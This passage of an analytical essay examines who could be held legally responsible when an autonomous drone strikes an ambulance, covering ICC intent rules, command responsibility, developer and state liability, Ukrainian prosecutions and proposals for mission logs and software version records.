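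The Rome Statute, the treaty that created the International Criminal Court (ICC), makes it a war crime to intentionally direct an attack against medical vehicles that properly display the emblem. Under Article 30, a prosecutor must normally prove intent and knowledge. People intend a result if they mean to cause it or are aware that it "will occur in the ordinary course of events". The court's judges have read those words as requiring near certainty, so awareness of a risk is not enough.

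#### The operator

A prosecutor would have to prove that the operator meant the drone to hit an ambulance or was practically certain that it would. An operator who launched the drone as ordered and then lost contact with it would almost certainly be acquitted. But if the operator had seen the red cross, marked the ambulance as the target and then lost the link, the crime would lie in marking it, and the jamming would only have removed the chance to stop the strike. If the operator had honestly mistaken the ambulance for a truck, the mistake would be a defence under Article 32 because it removes the intent.

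National courts can go further than the ICC. The First Additional Protocol requires states to punish those who wilfully make civilians the object of attack, and the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia held that "wilfully" includes recklessness. Many countries also punish manslaughter or neglect of duty. An operator who had ignored a warning about ambulances on that road would therefore face a much greater risk of conviction in a court at home than at the ICC.

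#### The commander

The argument that nobody had control is weakest here, because the commander chose the road and the setting. The hard part is proving what the commander knew. If one earlier flight in fifty had struck an ambulance, the commander knew of a risk, but the ICC would probably require more than that to convict over the next flight. If the commander ordered 500 such flights, some were almost certain to hit ambulances. The verdict may therefore depend on whether judges consider the single flight or the whole series, and existing cases give little guidance on such weapons.

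Article 28 of the Rome Statute holds military commanders responsible for crimes by forces under their effective control if they knew or "should have known" about the crimes and did not take all reasonable measures to prevent or punish them. The rule applies only when someone other than the commander commits a crime. Human Rights Watch points out that a drone cannot commit a crime because it has no guilty mind, so its commander cannot be responsible for failing to prevent one. It adds that a commander cannot punish a drone.

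This objection is right if the drone is the subordinate. But people also serve under the commander, and a prosecutor could use Article 28 if one of them had committed a crime, perhaps by deliberately sending drones at ambulances. If every member of the crew acted in good faith, Article 28 would not apply, and a reckless commander could escape conviction at the ICC. This gap in the law is much narrower than the claim that nobody is to blame suggests, and states could close it by making reckless use of such a weapon a crime.

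Human Rights Watch also asks whether one machine's past unlawful acts would put a commander on notice about other machines. They should if the drones run the same software, because identical copies of a program will probably share the same fault, whereas one soldier's crime is fairly weak evidence about the next soldier.

#### The developer

The ICC tries people, not companies. To convict an engineer of assisting the crime, a prosecutor would normally have to prove that the engineer acted for the purpose of facilitating it. Selling carelessly written software for profit does not meet that standard. Hiding a test in which the drone attacked ambulances would be far worse, but even then the engineer's purpose may have been to win a contract.

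Victims could bring a civil claim instead, but according to Human Rights Watch it would probably fail in the United States. A military contractor is immune from claims over a design defect if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the product met them, and the contractor warned the government of dangers that only the contractor knew about. Another exception protects contractors from claims by people whom American forces direct force against in combat. The warning condition gives companies a reason to tell the government about dangers, but it doesn't help the ambulance driver's family win compensation.

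Campaigners for a treaty do not entirely agree about how far developers should be liable. Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026), in *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules*, wants companies to be liable and objects that the UN expert group's text gives them no responsibility. Human Rights Watch worries that such liability would often be unfair, since a developer has limited control over how an army uses a drone. It also worries that commanders might take more risks if they expected the manufacturer to be blamed. It would be fairer to hold developers liable for what they do control, such as whether they reported test results honestly and told users what an update had changed.

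#### The state

The state is the easiest to hold legally responsible. Article 91 of the First Additional Protocol makes a party to a conflict responsible for everything its armed forces do and requires it to pay compensation, where appropriate, for violations. Nobody would have to prove which officer made the mistake or what that officer intended. Human Rights Watch accepted in 2015 that responsibility could be assigned "relatively easily to the user state".

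The victims' government would still have to show that the attacker broke a rule. Striking an ambulance by mistake is not automatically a violation if the attacker took all feasible care. Here the evidence would be strong, because the commander let a drone search unsupervised on a road that ambulances could be expected to use. It would be stronger still if the software had never been trained to recognise the emblem.

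Article 36 of the Protocol requires a state that develops or acquires a new weapon to determine whether the law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. In the ambulance case, it matters whether reviewers examined this version of the software in the mode that searches without a link. Article 36 creates no crime, so no one could be convicted just because a review was missing. But if reviewers had warned about ambulances and the commander had read their review, it might be the best available evidence of what the commander knew.

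States do not have to publish their Article 36 weapons reviews, and it is disputed when they must repeat them. An article in The Cove proposes a new review when developers update, retrain or replace the model in software that recommends targets, and notes that scholars are still debating whether the law requires one. The case for a new review is stronger when a drone selects its own target, since an update can directly change what the drone strikes.

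Human Rights Watch objects that compensation neither punishes anyone nor expresses moral judgement, which is a fair objection to relying on state responsibility alone. A state inquiry could, however, tell relatives who made the decisions and why, which is part of what Sparrow thinks they are owed. Collecting compensation is harder, because states are generally immune from claims in each other's courts. The Council of Europe set up a register in 2023 of claims for damage that Russia has caused in Ukraine, but the register cannot make Russia pay.

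### Kherson, Ukrainian prosecutions and Zaporizhzhia

The best-documented drone crimes in Ukraine involve a great deal of human control. The UN's Independent International Commission of Inquiry on Ukraine, which investigates but cannot convict anyone, concluded in May 2025 that Russian drone attacks on civilians along the Dnipro river in Kherson province amounted to war crimes and to murder as a crime against humanity. That October it extended its findings to parts of the Dnipropetrovsk and Mykolaiv provinces. It also found that the attacks had forced people from their homes, which it treated as the crime of forcible transfer.

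It could infer intent largely because people were steering the drones. Operators watched their victims on live video, followed them and attacked, and Russian channels then posted some of the footage. Human control did not protect these civilians, but it left much better evidence of intent than a drone searching by itself would have.

Ukrainian prosecutors have brought cases against Russian drone operators, and Ukrainian law allows courts to try suspects in their absence. Proving that a drone killed a civilian is often easier than proving who was flying it. Most of the suspects are also in Russia or in territory that Russia holds. A conviction in absence creates an official record and makes travel risky for the operator, but the operator won't serve the sentence unless Ukraine or another country arrests them.

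The ICC can try Russians for crimes in Ukraine even though Russia is not a member. Ukraine joined the court in January 2025, but declared that for seven years it would not accept the court's jurisdiction over war crimes by its own nationals. The declaration could matter if a Ukrainian drone that selected its own target killed civilians.

The July 2026 strike on the petrol station in Zaporizhzhia has come closer than any other to producing an inquiry into autonomous targeting. Ukrainian investigators examined the wreckage, but no trial appears to have begun by early December. Castellanos-Jankiewicz writes that the drone failed to clear a building and exploded near people who were sheltering, and asks who intended the three deaths, given that the operators "selected a target category, not a victim".

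The law does not require an attacker to have a particular victim in mind, so someone who shells a market can be guilty of a war crime without knowing who is shopping there. If the petrol station was a civilian object, sending an armed drone to destroy it could be a war crime whichever part of the station the software aimed at. If it was a lawful target, perhaps because it supplied army vehicles, a prosecutor would have to prove that the attacker knew the civilian harm would be clearly excessive. The responsibility gap would be much more serious if Russian forces had sent the drone to a military depot and its software had selected the petrol station instead.

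Meduza reports a Ukrainian statement that Russia had been testing autonomous drones in Zaporizhzhia since May. If that is correct, the results of those flights would be important evidence, because commanders who had watched the drones miss in a city for two months could not easily claim they had no reason to expect civilian deaths in July.

### What evidence survives

Drones that fly without a link can leave so few records that violations become "harder to verify and easier to deny", according to Small Wars Journal. Castellanos-Jankiewicz considers it impossible, even after a strike, to verify what such drones detected or targeted. That is often true of what the drone detected, but people's decisions can more often be verified because there was always some evidence of them outside the drone.

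| Evidence | What it could establish | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Orders, search area and lost-link setting | What the commander chose, and when | The attacker holds them |
| Software version, test results and legal review | What the drone was likely to attack and who knew | The attacker or developer holds them, and may not keep old versions |
| Video sent before the link failed | What the operator saw and marked | It ends before the last part of the flight |
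| Wreckage | Whether the drone had a radio; sometimes its code and maps | The explosion or encryption may make it useless |
| Recordings of radio signals | Whether the drone was transmitting and whether anyone was jamming | They do not show what the drone selected |
| Witnesses, street cameras and ambulance records | Where the ambulance was and whether its emblem was visible | They reveal little about the attacker's knowledge |

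Investigators in Zaporizhzhia were fortunate that the drone's computer was unencrypted. Meduza also reports that some drones from the attacks failed to explode and stayed largely intact. Investigators would have learned much less from a single encrypted drone that exploded as intended.

When a drone searches for its own target, people make their last decisions at or before launch, so the records kept on the ground are the most useful for assigning blame. Even in the 2024 trial near Chasiv Yar, from which no video came back, somebody must have chosen an area and given permission. But the attacker usually holds such records and has strong reasons to keep them from an enemy's prosecutors.

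### Mission logs, version records and mandatory investigations

The article in The Cove proposes that Australian units complete a record after every strike that AI recommended. The record would list the model, its confidence score, the checks people made and any doubts about the training data. Senior headquarters would collect the records and look for patterns.

The idea would suit attack drones if the record also covered the search area and the lost-link setting. The record would take little effort to make, and most of it would remain after the drone was destroyed because the crew could complete that part before launch. The confidence score is probably the least useful entry. In the article's opening scene, a commander has ninety seconds to judge a recommendation with a score of 0.94. That score may describe how closely an image matches the training data, which is not the same as a 94 per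 cent chance that the target is lawful.

Version records could be valuable because investigators can rerun a drone's software, unlike a soldier's decision. If they have the exact version, they can show it pictures of the ambulance from different angles and in different light and count how often it reports a truck. The results would show whether the mistake was a fluke or one that anybody who had tested the software would have expected, which is much of what a court needs to know about recklessness. They would not prove what happened on the day, because the drone's own pictures are gone. Developers would have to keep every version that an army used in combat to make such tests possible, even if they updated the software each week.

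A recorder tough enough to survive the explosion would preserve more, but it would add weight and cost to a weapon that armies buy because it is cheap. An enemy could also recover it and learn how the drone works, so most armies would probably refuse to fit one. It would be more realistic for the drone to send back a few images and status messages until the link is lost, although this would miss the rest of the flight, which matters most in the ambulance case.

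A log is reliable only if the people who keep it are honest. Automatically sending a copy to an office outside the unit, before anyone knows how the strike turned out, would make the record harder to rewrite. The record-keeping duties in the US Senate's draft defence bill would help the Pentagon learn from mistakes, but relatives of the dead would benefit only if an independent investigator could see the files.

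Human Rights Watch notes that states already have a duty to investigate serious violations and prosecute those responsible, and that failing to investigate can itself breach human rights law. In practice, the armed force that carried out the strike usually decides whether there is enough suspicion to open an investigation. A stricter rule would require an inquiry whenever a drone lost its link and then attacked, even if no one had complained. The force would have to find out what the drone hit, for example by sending another drone to look. This would be burdensome in a war where thousands of drones fly each day, so the rule might have to be limited to drones that select their own targets.

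An outside body would be more credible. The First Additional Protocol provides for an international fact-finding commission, but it can investigate only with the consent of the states involved, and Russia withdrew its standing acceptance in 2019. Castellanos-Jankiewicz wants a treaty to place enforceable obligations on states that field unpredictable weapons, so that accountability no longer depends on proving one person's intent. One way would be to presume that a state had failed to take proper care if its drone struck an ambulance and the state could not produce the mission log and software version. A criminal court could not presume a commander's guilt, but a claims body could use the rule to award compensation. The rule would also give armies a good reason to keep the records.
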